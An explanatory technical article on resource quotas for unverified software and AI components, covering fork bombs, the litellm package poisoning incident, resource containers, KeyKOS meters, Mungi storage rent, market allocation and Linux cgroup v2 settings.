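# Resource quotas for unverified software and AI components

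## What a resource quota limits

A resource quota limits how much of a finite resource, such as processor time, memory, disk space or network traffic, a piece of software may use. It can also limit how many programs the software may have running at once. Operating systems, language runtimes and cloud platforms enforce quotas. Some operators set them for billing or planning, others for protection. Most computers run some components (plugins, drivers, processes, AI agents and the tools those agents call) that nobody has checked well enough to rely on. A quota stops such an unverified component from starving the others, which means taking so much of a resource that they cannot do their work.

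A fork bomb is the clearest example of starvation. On Unix-like systems, a running program, or process, can copy itself by calling a function named fork. A fork bomb calls fork in an endless loop, and the copies run the same loop, so the number of processes keeps doubling. After fourteen rounds, one process has become 16,384. Each one takes a slot in the process table, the operating system's list of everything that is running, and competes for processor time. Once the table is full, nobody can start a new program, including most of the tools an administrator would use to stop the bomb. Memory may stay half empty throughout, because modern Unix systems let a copy share its parent's memory until one of them changes it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller* classes process numbers as "a fundamental resource" with their own limit, because a program can easily use them all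 up while staying within every memory limit.

Reports of programs like this date back to 1969 and still appear. On 24 March 2026, one froze an engineer's laptop at FutureSearch, a company with an AI research product. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) traces it to litellm, a Python library for calling language models from different providers. Somebody had uploaded a poisoned version to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. When Cursor, an AI code editor, started a plugin that depended on litellm, the poisoned version was downloaded automatically. It contained a file that Python runs every time it starts. The file started another Python process, which ran the file again. The laptop had 48 GB of memory, and by the engineer's account in FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, its processor was soon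 at 100% with 11,000 processes running. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) puts the download at 10:58 and the forced reboot at 11:09.

The laptop had a process limit, but the engineer had set it to 16,000 to suit machine-learning work, and the machine became unusable well before the fork bomb reached that limit. A cap protects the other components only if it is below the point where their performance starts to degrade. Claude Code, the AI coding assistant that the engineer used to investigate, proposed 2,048 instead. That might have kept the laptop responsive, but this limit counts all of one user's processes together, so the bomb would have used up the engineer's allowance and new programs would still have failed to start.

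Whoever poisoned the package wanted to steal credentials, and the fork bomb was a bug in the launcher. A package with the same bug and no malicious code would also have crashed the laptop. The crash did not depend on reading or altering anyone's data.

In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) wrote that one user can harm another by destroying or modifying data, by reading or copying data without permission, or by degrading the service the other user gets. His examples of the third harm are using up all the disk space and taking more than a fair share of processing time, with a system crash as the extreme case. He added that all three reasons for wanting protection are just as strong if one replaces "user" with "program". A plugin is therefore worth worrying about even on a laptop with a single owner.

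Lampson also described an idealised system that prevents the first two harms but not the third. Its processes share nothing and communicate only by messages, which the system stamps with the sender's true identity, so no process can touch another's data. But nobody can stop a runaway process, which does no damage but wastes resources. Lampson considered this a major flaw. If process A calls process B and B might never answer, A can ask a reliable system process to send it a message after a set time. When that message arrives, A stops waiting and takes corrective action, but B keeps running.

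A timer alone lets the caller stop waiting but does not reduce the load. Killing B at the deadline is better, but ten seconds is long enough to fill memory or a process table, and *Sandbox mechanics*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, warns that a timeout alone cannot prevent either. Elapsed time is also a poor measure of resource use. In the slides' example, a job finishes ten seconds after it starts but uses only five seconds of processor time, because it spends the other five waiting for its turn.

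### Quota, share, reservation, rate limit

"Quota" is the general term for a cap on how much of a resource a component may use, either in total or per period. A cap per period is a rate limit. A share is a relative claim, expressed as a weight, that matters only when several components compete for the same resource. A reservation keeps a stated amount available for one component whatever the others do. The Linux kernel documentation's *cgroup v2* defines close equivalents called limits, weights, and (for reservations) protections and allocations. Under its weight rule, a component with weight *w* receives a fraction of the resource equal to *w* divided by the sum of the weights of all components that can use the resource at that moment. The sum excludes idle components, so no capacity goes unused while any component can use it.

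To illustrate the differences, suppose a machine with eight processor cores runs a server that its owner trusts and an unverified plugin. The machine supplies eight core-seconds of processor time every second. The plugin uses every core it can get, and the server is either idle or does the same. When both are busy and the setting favours neither, they split the processor time evenly.

| Setting | Server idle | Both busy |
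|---|---|---|
| Total quota: plugin may use 3,600 core-seconds, ever | Plugin runs on 8 cores for 7.5 minutes, then stops for good | 4 cores each for 15 minutes, then the server has all 8 |
| Rate limit: plugin may use 200 ms of processor time in every 100 ms | Plugin averages 2 cores; 6 stand idle | Server 6, plugin 2 |
| Share: server has weight 300, plugin 100 | Plugin has all 8 | Server 6, plugin 2 |
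| Reservation: 6 cores for the server alone | Plugin has 2; 6 stand idle | Server 6, plugin 2 |
| Reservation: 6 cores for the server, lent out while it does not need them | Plugin has all 8 | Server 6, plugin 2 |

The total quota limits what the plugin can ever cost its owner, but it does not protect the server for the first 15 minutes. All the other rows give the same split on a busy machine, so an operator who tests these two components only under full load could not tell those rows apart.

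If a third component is added with the default weight of 100, no limit, and as much demand for CPU as the others, the server's share under the weights drops to 300/500 of the machine, or 4.8 cores. Under the rate limit, the plugin still gets its 2 cores, but the server now splits the remaining 6 with the third component and ends up with 3. Only a reservation still gives the server 6. A cap on the plugin limits only the plugin, so it protects the server only to the extent that somebody has also capped everything else and checked the total. Linux does not check the total, so limits may add up to more than the machine has. For instance, if the server and the plugin are each capped at 6 cores, the caps total 12, and when both are busy each gets 4 and neither reaches its cap. For exclusive allocations, Linux's developers specify that the system should reject any set that exceeds the supply.

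A rate limit also lets a component use its whole allowance at once. If the server is otherwise idle, the plugin can run on all eight cores for 25 milliseconds, which uses up its 200 milliseconds of CPU time, and then stop for the remaining 75 milliseconds of the period. It averages two cores, but at any instant it is using either eight or none. The difference is unnoticeable for most purposes, but it can matter a good deal for a component that must react within a few milliseconds.

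### Resources that the system can take back, and resources it cannot

Lending out the server's cores is safe because processor time is easy to recover. The operating system interrupts the plugin, saves the state of its computation and gives the core to the server. The plugin resumes later, delayed but otherwise unaffected. *Deadlocks*, a textbook chapter on operating systems, calls a resource preemptible if the system can take it from its owner with no ill effects, and nonpreemptible if taking it would make the computation fail. The chapter gives a CD recorder as an example of a nonpreemptible resource, because giving it to another process halfway through a disc produces a garbled disc.

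The chapter counts memory as preemptible and gives the example of a machine with 32 MB of memory and two processes that need 32 MB each. The system writes one process's memory to disk, runs the other, and later swaps them back. This works only while there is disk space to write to. Without it, data that exists only in memory cannot be moved, and the system can recover the space only by ending the process. Disk space is even harder to recover, because a file outlives the process that wrote it and freeing the space means deleting something that somebody may want. The kernel developers make a similar distinction when they call memory stateful and say that weights usually suit stateless resources.

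For a held resource, the limit therefore has to be in place before the component starts. If the plugin uses too much processor time, the scheduler can correct that within milliseconds, but no such correction exists for a full disk. Process slots on Linux behave like disk space in this respect. At the limit, a call to fork returns an error instead of creating a process, so a cap of 128 set in advance stops a fork bomb at 128 processes. If an administrator sets the same cap after the plugin has created 11,000 processes, the cap removes none of them, and the count stays above the limit until something kills them.

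A limit set early can still be the wrong limit, as another example from *Deadlocks* shows. A Unix system has 100 process slots and is running ten programs, each of which needs to create 12 subprocesses. After each has created 9, the ten programs and their 90 subprocesses fill the table, and all ten programs loop forever, trying to fork and failing. None of them is malicious or uses more slots than it needs. Capping each program at ten slots would not help, because each already got stuck at ten. Each needs 13 slots to finish, so seven can run together, using 91, while three wait. Somebody has to decide that before handing out the slots. *Deadlocks* rates the chance of this accident as minuscule and reports that most operating systems ignore it. Ignoring it is sensible if the programs only run together by coincidence, but not if a component forks without end.

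### Access and use

Linux uses namespaces to control what a component can reach and control groups, or cgroups, to control how much it can consume. A namespace wraps a global resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own isolated instance of it (Linux man-pages, *namespaces(7)*). Cgroups organise processes into hierarchical groups whose resource use the system can limit and monitor (Linux man-pages, *cgroups(7)*).

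The UT Austin slides demonstrate how namespaces hide processes, with a shell started in new namespaces. The shell lists the running processes and finds almost nothing but itself, as process number 1. When it tries to kill process 4242, which is running on the host, it gets a "no such process" error. The shell cannot directly attack a process it cannot name. But it still uses the host's processors and memory, so a fork bomb inside it would take processor time from process 4242 just as one outside would. Conversely, a component limited to one core and one gigabyte of memory can still read any file its user can read, including a private key only a few kilobytes long.

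Lampson's first two harms thus concern what a component can access, and the third mostly concerns how much it uses. Denying access to a resource also prevents a component from consuming any of it, so a component with no network connection needs no bandwidth limit.

### The trusted enforcer

If a job may have 128 processes, the kernel refuses to create a 129th, whether that process would have been malicious, mistaken or useful. To enforce the quota, the kernel only has to compare a count with the limit. Predicting a program's consumption from its code is far harder, and no general method can decide even whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Quotas therefore suit components that nobody understands. The UT Austin slides apply them to a job that grades code submitted by students, limiting it to one gigabyte of memory, one processor and 128 processes.

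Counting works only if the component cannot get the resource without being counted. It has to request memory and new processes from the kernel. It does not have to request processor time, but a hardware timer interrupts it and returns control to the kernel whether or not it cooperates. The same slides contrast this kind of enforcement with cooperative arrangements, such as the environment variable that tells a program where to look for other programs. A program can ignore that variable, just as it can ignore a limit that its own code is supposed to check.

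The component must also be unable to raise its own limit. On Linux, an administrator can delegate a cgroup to a component. The component can then divide its allowance among its own children but cannot change the files that set the overall allowance. The system must also count everything the component uses, though in practice the count is never quite complete. The kernel developers describe their memory tracking as "not completely water-tight", and work that the system does on a component's behalf can be charged to the wrong cgroup.

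In the late 1990s, hosting companies were reluctant to run their customers' programs because existing operating systems could not stop a program from using too many resources, by accident or by design. In *Xenoservers*, Reed, Pratt and colleagues proposed a server that would run code from anyone willing to pay, and would charge for processor time, guarantees of future processor time, network packets, disk reads and more. They placed the enforcement underneath the Java virtual machine, the layer that executes Java programs, so that bugs in that layer could not compromise the whole system. They argued that, with these measures, the worst an application could do to its host was "to waste its own money".

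That claim seems right for the host's resources, provided the accounting is complete, but it does not extend to anyone else. A program can stay within its quota and still send packets to attack a third machine or return a wrong answer.

A tight process limit would not have stopped the malware in the litellm package from stealing data. The malware searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, encrypted what it found and sent it to an outside server, which takes only a few processes and a small upload. A limit might even have helped the malware by preventing its fork bomb. FutureSearch's engineer agreed with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that without the fork bomb the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer, and the forced reboot interrupted it while it was installing a permanent foothold, leaving an empty file. Linux counts how often a group of processes hits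 its limit, so a quota can raise an alarm as well as prevent a crash, if somebody reads the counter.

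## Deciding who is charged for each piece of work

Every quota applies to an account, the entity that the system charges for the resources used. Researchers call this a resource principal. Most operating systems treat each process as an account. That works while one process does one job for one party, but many web servers had stopped working this way by the late 1990s. *Resource Containers* (Banga, Druschel and Mogul, 1999) described servers in which a single process handled hundreds or even thousands of network connections, because starting a new process for each one had proved slow. The kernel charged the work for all these connections to one account. If one client's requests took most of the processor time, the kernel could only slow the whole server down or leave it alone, and neither would protect the other clients.

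Much of a web server's work also happens inside the kernel, which has to receive and assemble packets before the server can read a request. An arriving packet interrupts whatever program happens to be running, and most systems charged the processing to that program or to nobody. Banga and colleagues tested a server that always handled one high-priority client's requests first, while a growing number of low-priority clients saturated it. The high-priority client's response time still rose sharply, because the kernel processed all packets in order of arrival before the server could choose among the requests.

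A process can also be too small a unit to charge. Producing a page of search results may require both the server process and a second process that runs the search program. Separating them prevents a crash in one from damaging the other, but they are doing one job for one client, who should be charged for both. Charging individual threads (the separate sequences of execution within a process) does not solve the problem, because one thread may serve many connections in turn and one connection may need several threads.

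### Separating protection from charging

Banga and colleagues kept the process as the unit of protection, which determines what memory the code can access, and added a kernel object, the resource container, as the unit of charging. Each container is charged for all the processor time, memory and network buffers that one activity uses, and it stores that activity's limits and priority.

Each thread is bound to one container at a time, and the application can change that binding. A single-threaded server creates a container for every new connection. Before working on client A's request, it binds the thread to A's container, and the kernel then charges A for whatever the thread does, including work inside the kernel. When the server switches to client B, it binds the thread to B's container. It also binds each connection's socket, the kernel's endpoint for that connection, to the matching container,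 so that the kernel can charge the right client for packets that arrive while the server is working for another client. If A's request needs a separate program, the server passes A's container to that program.

The kernel decides when to run a thread based partly on how much processor time the thread has used recently. A thread that had just switched to a new client's container would appear to have used none, so the kernel records which containers the thread has served recently and schedules it based on their combined allocations and usage.

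On the 500 MHz workstation Banga and colleagues used, changing a binding took 1.04 microseconds, creating a container 2.36 and destroying one 2.10. Together these take 5.5 microseconds, or 1.6% of the 338 microseconds the server needed to deliver a small file over a new connection. When the server created a container for every request, its throughput stayed effectively the same.

The scheme relies on the server to change the bindings at the right moments. An owner can reasonably trust the server with that, but not an unverified component. *Resource Containers* lists operations that include moving a container to a different parent or to no parent, and having no parent frees it from the parent's limit. Banga and colleagues acknowledged that a practical version would need rules about who may do this, but left the subject out for lack of space. Without such rules, a hostile program that can manipulate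 its own container can escape its cap.

### Capping server-side programs and resisting a flood

In their next experiment, Banga and colleagues ran a server delivering small fixed files alongside programs that build web pages on demand. Each program needed about two seconds of processor time, thousands of times as much as delivering a file. With four programs running, the server process got 40% of the processor and delivered files at 44% of its maximum rate.

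The server got even that much only because the kernel failed to charge it for all of its network processing. Lazy Receiver Processing, an earlier system, corrects this error by charging each packet to the process that receives it. With this correction, the server delivered even fewer files, because it now shared the processor equally with the four programs and got only a fifth of it. The kernel still kept a separate account for each process, so a job that started more processes got more of the machine.

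Banga and colleagues then put the containers of all the page-building programs under one parent container, capped at 30% of the processor in one run and 10% in a second. The kernel enforced both caps almost exactly. The server delivered files at a nearly constant rate as the number of programs rose from one to five, because extra programs only divided the parent's allowance into smaller shares.

The flood experiment used SYN packets, which clients send to open a connection to a server. Malicious clients sent bogus SYN packets at a high rate while well-behaved clients requested a small file. On the unmodified system, the well-behaved clients' throughput was effectively zero at about 10,000 bogus packets per second. Banga and colleagues had the kernel notify the server when it dropped SYN packets because of a full queue. The server then used an address filter to move the offending clients to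 a separate, low-priority socket. The modified system still delivered 73% of its maximum throughput at 70,000 bogus packets per second.

The missing 27% went to handling interrupts, which works out at roughly 4 microseconds per bogus packet. The kernel has to do this work before it can tell whose packet it is and therefore whom to charge. The defence also fails if attackers can forge their source addresses, which Banga and colleagues left network operators to prevent.

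### Accounts arranged as a tree

The KeyKOS operating system nested its accounts long before resource containers did. Tymshare, a computer-services company that wanted to sell computer time to customers who did not trust one another, began developing KeyKOS in 1975, and the system went into production in January 1983. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, lists three founding requirements for the system, one of which was more accurate accounting than any system then offered.

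Programs in KeyKOS act on anything outside themselves through keys, which are unforgeable references that each grant a particular power over one object. Processor time comes from objects called meters, and a program can run only if it has a key to one. *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, 1986) specifies that this key lets the holder use the time on the meter but not change the amount. A program therefore cannot raise its own limit, which is the protection that the resource container prototype lacks. The meter counts down as the program runs. When it reaches zero, the program stops, but it loses no data and can continue if somebody adds time.

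All meters descend from a single prime meter, which never runs out. When a program uses a unit of time, the kernel deducts it from the program's own meter and from every meter above it. When one of these meters reaches zero, the kernel calls its keeper, a program attached to it in advance, according to Bill Frantz, who worked on the original system (Schnabel's discussion thread *Questions about KeyKOS*, 2019). The kernel gives the keeper a key that lets it add time and resume whatever had stopped. A customer could therefore write a keeper that divided their time among jobs however they liked, while Tymshare's meter further up still limited the total.

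Storage comes from space banks, which form a tree as well. A bank hands out storage in pages of 4,096 bytes, so a department that has bought one megabyte receives a bank holding 256 pages, from which it can create smaller banks for its own programs. Jonathan Shapiro, who carried the design over into two successors, EROS and Coyotos, explained in *Re: EROS/Coyotos address spaces* (2005) that the system reclaims storage when somebody destroys a bank, not when a program ends. It then takes back every page that the bank and all its descendants have handed out. This suits an unverified component because its owner does not need to know what it allocated or whether it cleaned up, and only that component's data is lost. Shapiro conceded that the version he described had one gap, which was that it did not charge anyone for the storage holding the banks' own records.

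KeyKOS did not fully solve the problem of the shared server. When a client's program calls a service, the service runs on its own meter, not the client's. Mark Miller, a computer scientist who knew the system well, confirmed this in Schnabel's thread. One demanding client can therefore use up time that the service needs for the others. In seL4, a later kernel of the same family, a service can instead run on processor time borrowed from the client. For storage, Coyotos has the client give the service a space bank, from which the service takes whatever it needs for that client.

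### Granting more than the parent has

Suppose a parent account holds 100 units and grants 50 units to each of its three children. KeyKOS permits this because the parent's meter goes down with every unit that any child uses. The parent could instead make grants that add up to 100, such as 34, 33 and 33.

| What the children try to use | Grants of 34, 33 and 33 | Grants of 50 each |
|---|---|---|
| A wants 50; B and C want 10 each | A stops at 34; 46 units go unused | All three finish; 30 units remain |
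| All want 50 and run at the same pace | They stop at 34, 33 and 33 | Each stops at 33⅓, when the parent runs out |
| A and B want 50 each; C wants 50, but starts later | They stop at 34, 33 and 33 | A and B finish; C gets nothing |

In the last case, C cannot run even though its own meter still reads 50. The kernel calls the keeper of whichever meter ran out, here the parent's, so it would not call a keeper on C's meter.

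The amount that a child can count on, whatever its siblings do, follows from the grants. If the parent holds *P* and child *i* has a grant of *gᵢ*, that child is certain of

min(*gᵢ*, max(0, *P* − the sum of the other children's grants)).

If a parent with a quota of 100 grants its three children 34, 33 and 33, each child is guaranteed its whole grant. If it grants them 50 each, any two children can use the whole quota, so no child is guaranteed anything. If it grants them 40 each, any two can use at most 80, so each child is guaranteed 20 and may get up to 40.

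An over-granted child thus has a cap but at most a partial reservation. This works well for ordinary programs that seldom all need their maximum at once, but it is risky for A if B and C are unverified, because together they can leave A with nothing while each stays within its grant. The owner can fix this by creating an intermediate account with 50 units and putting B and C under it, each still with a grant of 50. A is then certain of 50. B can still use 50 when C is idle, and C is the only sibling that can starve it. The same arithmetic applies when an AI agent divides its budget among other agents it starts.

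The arithmetic is the same for storage, but storage can be released and reused. If A and B hold 50 pages each, C has to wait until one of them releases some or someone destroys a bank. A bank with a limit of 2 can have a child bank with a limit of 18, but the lower limit applies.

Shapiro was sceptical of setting any limits on individual programs. In *Re: Approaches to storage allocation*, Walfield (2005) asked him how a client could know how much storage to give a service, since a misbehaving service might use up all of it. Shapiro (2005), in a reply with the same title, answered that the client cannot know without a statement of the service's needs. "Either you know what the space requirement is or quotas are stupid," he wrote. He proposed to set aside enough storage for the window in which the user manages running programs, give every other program its own bank with no limit, and destroy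 the bank of any program that goes wrong.

This seems sensible on a personal computer while someone is using it. Shapiro argued that programs on a general-purpose system misbehave rarely enough for people to deal with each case as it comes up. On an unattended server, however, nobody is there to notice, and a hostile component can do the same thing again as soon as it restarts. The separate bank is still useful in both settings because whoever intervenes can destroy it.

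The tree of meters turned out to have more problems than the tree of banks. In Shah's thread *Questions regarding KeyKOS, EROS, CapROS* (2026), Shapiro recalled that the amounts left on sibling meters were also supposed to determine how the siblings divided the parent's time from moment to moment. Researchers in the 1990s had little success finding a fair way to do this. The scheme could not guarantee when a program would start or whether it would meet a deadline, and it became fragile on machines with several processors. The tree could also grow without bound, which let clever abusers interfere with scheduling. Shapiro thought even then that meters needed replacing, and Norm Hardy, one of the KeyKOS developers, reluctantly agreed. Deducting time along a chain of accounts works well for limiting a component's total use, but a system needs another mechanism to decide which component runs next.

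### Fixed allowances and rising rents

A tree of accounts does not determine how large each grant should be. The usual answer is a fixed allowance per user, and Heiser, Lam and Russell describe its problems for disk space in *Resource Management in the Mungi Single-Address-Space Operating System*. As with the grants above, the system must either leave much of the disk empty or sometimes refuse a user who is well within the allowance. A fixed allowance also does not reflect how valuable the data is or whether the user needs the space for an hour or a year.

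An attacker can exploit the way Unix disk quotas charge each file to its owner. A file can have several names, and it stays on the disk until the last one is removed. The attacker gives extra names to a victim's files and keeps those names in a directory the victim cannot read. When the victim deletes the files, only the victim's own names for them disappear. The files still count against the victim's quota, which eventually runs out. The victim cannot find out who is responsible without asking an administrator to search the disk.

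In Mungi, an experimental operating system from the University of New South Wales, stored data pays rent. Every object, meaning a block of stored data, has a bank account behind it, and the kernel refuses to create an object without one. About once a day, a background program charges each account for the space that its objects occupy. The rent per page depends on *u*, the fraction of total storage in use:

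rent = 1 + 4*p* · *u*² · exp(*u*/(1 − *u*) − 1)

The administrator chooses *p*, the proportion by which the rent has risen when storage is half full. With *p* = 0.1, the rent is 1.1 at half full, about 1.7 at 70%, 6.1 at 80% and 967 at 90%. Users hardly notice the increase until space runs short, when they have a strong reason to delete what they no longer need.

Accounts also need an income, so each one draws a regular salary from a parent account, up to a root account with unlimited funds. Mungi taxes balances so that a user can't save up during a long holiday and buy everyone else out on returning. Just before each salary payment, the tax reduces a balance worth *β* salaries to *b*(1 − exp(−*β*/*b*)), where the administrator sets *b*. It takes little from small balances and most of any large one. With *b* = 10 and a salary every day, an account that pays no rent levels off at about 4.8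 days' salary.

Mungi also prevents the attack on Unix quotas. Anyone who can read an account can ask the system to delete any object charged to it, even one they have no other right to access, so nobody has to keep being charged for data they do not want.

Rent influences people slowly, and only if they read their bills. To keep storage operations fast, Mungi does its accounting only at the daily charge, not when a program takes up more space. An overdrawn account cannot create new objects, but its existing ones can keep growing. A runaway program could therefore fill the disk in minutes, long before the first charge at the higher rate, so an unverified component would still need a hard limit. It is also unclear how people would respond to rent in practice, because Heiser and colleagues had a prototype but no community of real users to test it with.

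### Prices and auctions

The most ambitious proposal is to let programs buy and sell resources. Miller and Drexler (1988) argued in *Markets and Computation* that no central rule can allocate a large system's resources well, because the knowledge of which task matters most at a given moment is spread across thousands of programmers. A price conveys some of that knowledge. A program can decide whether to buy memory by comparing the price with what the memory is worth to it, without information about which other programs need memory or why.

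One example is a program that has computed a result and must decide whether to keep it or recompute it when somebody asks again. It should keep the result if storage costs less than recomputing it for every expected request. If the program expects five requests an hour and each recomputation costs 0.5 units, keeping the result is worth 2.5 units an hour. The program therefore keeps the result if storage costs 2 units an hour. If the price rises to 3, it deletes the result, which frees the space for somebody who values it more. Under a fixed allowance, a program with spare room has no reason to delete anything.

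Miller and Drexler also criticised schedulers that give every process an equal turn. Under such a scheduler, a program can take processor time from the others by starting more processes, as the page-building programs did to the web server. A program gains nothing from this if it is charged for each process.

When processor time is sold by auction, a process whose bid is too low does not run, so it cannot raise its bid. *Incentive Engineering* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) proposes bids that rise automatically, with each process submitting an opening bid and a rate of increase. At the start of each time slice, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so it has no reason to guess what the others are offering. If slices sell for 50 units and a process enters at zero with a bid that rises by 2 units per millisecond, it runs after 25 milliseconds, provided it has the money. If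 every process enters at zero and uses the fastest rate, they all take equal turns, as in ordinary round-robin scheduling.

The main objection is that this bidding uses the resources it is supposed to save. Somebody also has to write code to estimate what a slice of time or a page of memory is worth. Heiser and colleagues thought that the overhead would confine such markets to fairly large programs, and that applications would have to "play the markets" constantly or lose out. A cache, for example, would have to change its size whenever the price of storage changed.

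Miller and Drexler accepted much of this. They borrowed an argument from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why companies exist if markets are so efficient. Part of the answer is that negotiating and invoicing cost money, so people who work together all day do better under one management. Similarly, a large program can buy resources on the market and allocate them internally by conventional means, so the small objects inside it never bid. The container measurements give a rough idea of how large a piece of work must be to justify its own account. Even without any bidding, creating, binding and destroying an account added under 2% to a 338-microsecond web request, but the same steps would take more than five times as long as a one-microsecond function call.

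That reply deals with the overhead, but an unverified component poses a different problem for a market. A price restrains only a program that weighs it against the benefit of using the resource, and a runaway or hostile component will pay any price until its money runs out. The size of its account limits the harm to other programs, and somebody has to set that size in advance, just as with a fixed allowance. The advantage over separate limits on time and storage is that the component can spend the money on whichever resource it needs most. But while the money lasts, it can also outbid programs that are doing more useful work, so the owner still has to decide how much damage the component may do before its money runs out.

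## Setting limits on Linux processes and containers

On Linux, an owner limits a component's resource use by writing numbers into files. Suppose a machine with 8 processor cores and 32 GiB of memory runs a trusted service and one unverified plugin. The kernel can limit the plugin with version 2 of control groups (cgroups). *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) defines every setting, and kernel developers must update the document whenever they change one.

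### The cgroup tree

Cgroups appear as directories, usually under /sys/fs/cgroup. The administrator creates two side by side, named service and plugin, and writes "+cpu +memory +io +pids" to the cgroup.subtree_control file in the directory above them. This turns on four controllers, the parts of the kernel that manage processor time, memory, disk traffic and the number of processes. Files such as memory.max then appear in both directories, and the administrator sets a limit by writing a number to one of these files.

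Every process belongs to exactly one cgroup, and a new process starts in the cgroup of the process that created it. Any process the plugin launches therefore stays under the plugin's limits. The administrator should move the launcher into the cgroup before it starts the plugin, because when a running process is moved, the memory it already uses is still counted against the old cgroup.

As in KeyKOS, a parent's limit applies to the combined use of everything below it in the tree. Suppose the plugin may use 8 GiB of memory and creates two child cgroups, one for its parser and one for its indexer, each with a limit of 8 GiB. If the parser holds 6 GiB, the indexer can have at most 2 GiB. Each child cgroup also uses some kernel memory, and the plugin can create any number of them unless the administrator sets cgroup.max.descendants.

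These are reasonable starting values for the example, where "max" means no limit:

| File | Service | Plugin |
|---|---|---|
| cpu.weight | 300 | 100 |
| cpu.max | max | 400 ms per 100 ms (4 cores) |
| memory.low | 20 GiB | 0 |
| memory.high | max | 6 GiB |
| memory.max | max | 8 GiB |
| memory.swap.max | max | 0 |
| io.weight | 300 | 100 |
| io.max | max | 100 MB and 2,000 operations per second, each way |
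| pids.max | max | 128 |

The service's protected 20 GiB and the plugin's 8 GiB add up to 28, which leaves 4 GiB for the kernel and everything else.

### Processor time: cpu.weight and cpu.max

As in the earlier example, weights of 300 and 100 give the service three quarters of a busy machine and the plugin a quarter. Either one can use all 8 cores when the other is idle, unless a cap limits it. The kernel compares weights only between cgroups with the same parent. If the plugin starts a hundred processes, they share its quarter. In Banga and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, each page-building program took a full share of the machine.

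The cpu.max file sets a hard cap on a cgroup's processor time. It holds two numbers in microseconds, an allowance and a period. Once the cgroup's threads have together used the allowance, the kernel stops them until the next period begins.

The setting "50000 100000" allows 50 ms of processor time in every 100 ms, or half a core on average. Four busy threads on four cores use that up in 12.5 ms and then wait 87.5 ms. With allowance *Q* and period *P*, *n* busy threads on *n* cores run for *Q*/*n* and wait for *P* − *Q*/*n*, so eight threads on eight cores would run for 6.25 ms and wait 93.75 ms.

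These times are slightly idealised. According to the Linux kernel's *CFS Bandwidth Control*, each core draws on the allowance in slices of 5 ms by default. With ten slices for four cores, two threads would run for about 10 ms and the other two for about 15 ms. A core can also keep up to 1 ms of an unused slice for later. On 8 cores, a plugin whose threads often sleep may therefore exceed its allowance by as much as 8 ms in one period, although its average use over a longer time stays within the limit.

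A cap can slow the plugin's responses considerably even when its average processor use is below the limit. Suppose the plugin receives a request every 200 ms, at the start of a period, and each request needs 20 ms of work on each of four threads. That is 80 ms of processor time in every 200 ms, below the 100 ms the cap allows. Without a cap, the plugin would answer in 20 ms. With the cap, the threads run for 12.5 ms, wait for 87.5 ms and do the remaining 7.5 ms of work in the next period, so the answer takes 107.5 ms.

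| Cap on the plugin | Longest pause | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20 ms |
| 50 ms per 100 ms | 87.5 ms | 107.5 ms |
| 25 ms per 50 ms | 43.75 ms | 151.25 ms |
| 50 ms per 100 ms, plus up to 30 ms saved from earlier periods | None | 20 ms |
| 400 ms per 100 ms | None | 20 ms |

Halving both the quota and the period shortens the pauses but delays the answer, because less CPU time is available when the request arrives. A short period suits a component that has to do a little work often, and a long period suits one that works in occasional bursts. The cpu.max.burst setting, in the fourth row, lets the plugin save unused time up to a fixed amount. This helps only if the plugin has been idle enough beforehand, and it lets the plugin compete with the service for up to 80 ms in one period instead of 50 ms.

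In the last row, four threads cannot use more than 400 ms of processor time in 100 ms, so the kernel never stops them. This cap lets the plugin use half the machine continuously, so the weights have to protect the service when it is busy. For most plugins, this combination is better than a tight cap because the kernel can take a core back within milliseconds. A tight cap makes sense if somebody pays for the processor time, or if the plugin should run at the same speed whether the machine is quiet or busy.

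Both files apply only to processes under the normal scheduling policy. Linux also has real-time policies, which take precedence over it, so the plugin must not have the privilege to switch to one.

### Memory: memory.low, memory.high and memory.max

The memory controller counts a program's own data, the kernel's cached copies of file data (the page cache), various kernel structures and network buffers. To reclaim memory when it runs short, the kernel can drop cached file data if the disk holds the same contents, but it can free a program's own data only by moving it to swap space on disk.

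The service's memory.low setting is a soft protection. While the service uses no more than 20 GiB, the kernel reclaims its memory only if unprotected cgroups have none left to reclaim. However, the setting does not reserve memory. If the service is using 5 GiB and the plugin has no limit, the plugin can fill most of the rest of the machine. Without swap, the kernel cannot reclaim the memory holding the plugin's data when the service needs it, so protecting the service also requires a limit on the plugin.

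The hard version, memory.min, prevents the kernel from ever reclaiming the protected memory. If no other memory can be reclaimed, the kernel starts killing processes, so a high memory.min can cause the crashes the owner wanted to prevent. Unless the service cannot tolerate any reclaim, memory.low is safer.

The plugin has a soft limit and a hard one. When its memory use passes the soft limit, memory.high, which is set to 6 GiB, the kernel slows its processes down and makes them reclaim memory. The kernel never kills them for exceeding this limit, so their use can keep rising if they allocate memory faster than the kernel can reclaim it. Heo recommends memory.high as the main control because people find it hard to predict how much memory a program needs. With only a hard limit, a guess that is too low gets the program killed, so most people guess high and waste memory. An owner can instead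 lower memory.high gradually until the program becomes noticeably slower.

The soft limit, memory.high, works well for a program somebody is watching. An unverified plugin also needs memory.max, because memory.high cannot be relied on to stop it, and a plugin stuck at the soft limit may run very slowly for hours. If memory.max is set to 8 GiB, the kernel tries to reclaim memory from the plugin when it reaches that limit. If that fails, the kernel kills a process in the plugin's cgroup, which can happen even while the machine has 15 GiB free. Killing one process may leave the plugin half working, so the owner can set memory.oom.group to make the kernel kill all its processes together.

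Neither limit includes swap, which is unlimited unless memory.swap.max is set. On a machine with 16 GiB of swap, a plugin with a memory.max of 8 GiB could accumulate 24 GiB of data without exceeding its limit, using up swap space that other programs might need and keeping the disk busy. Setting memory.swap.max to zero prevents this, but the kernel will then kill a plugin that briefly needs more than 8 GiB instead of letting it slow down. A small swap allowance is a compromise, though Heo warns against relying on swapping for untrusted programs, which can obstruct it by continually accessing their memory.

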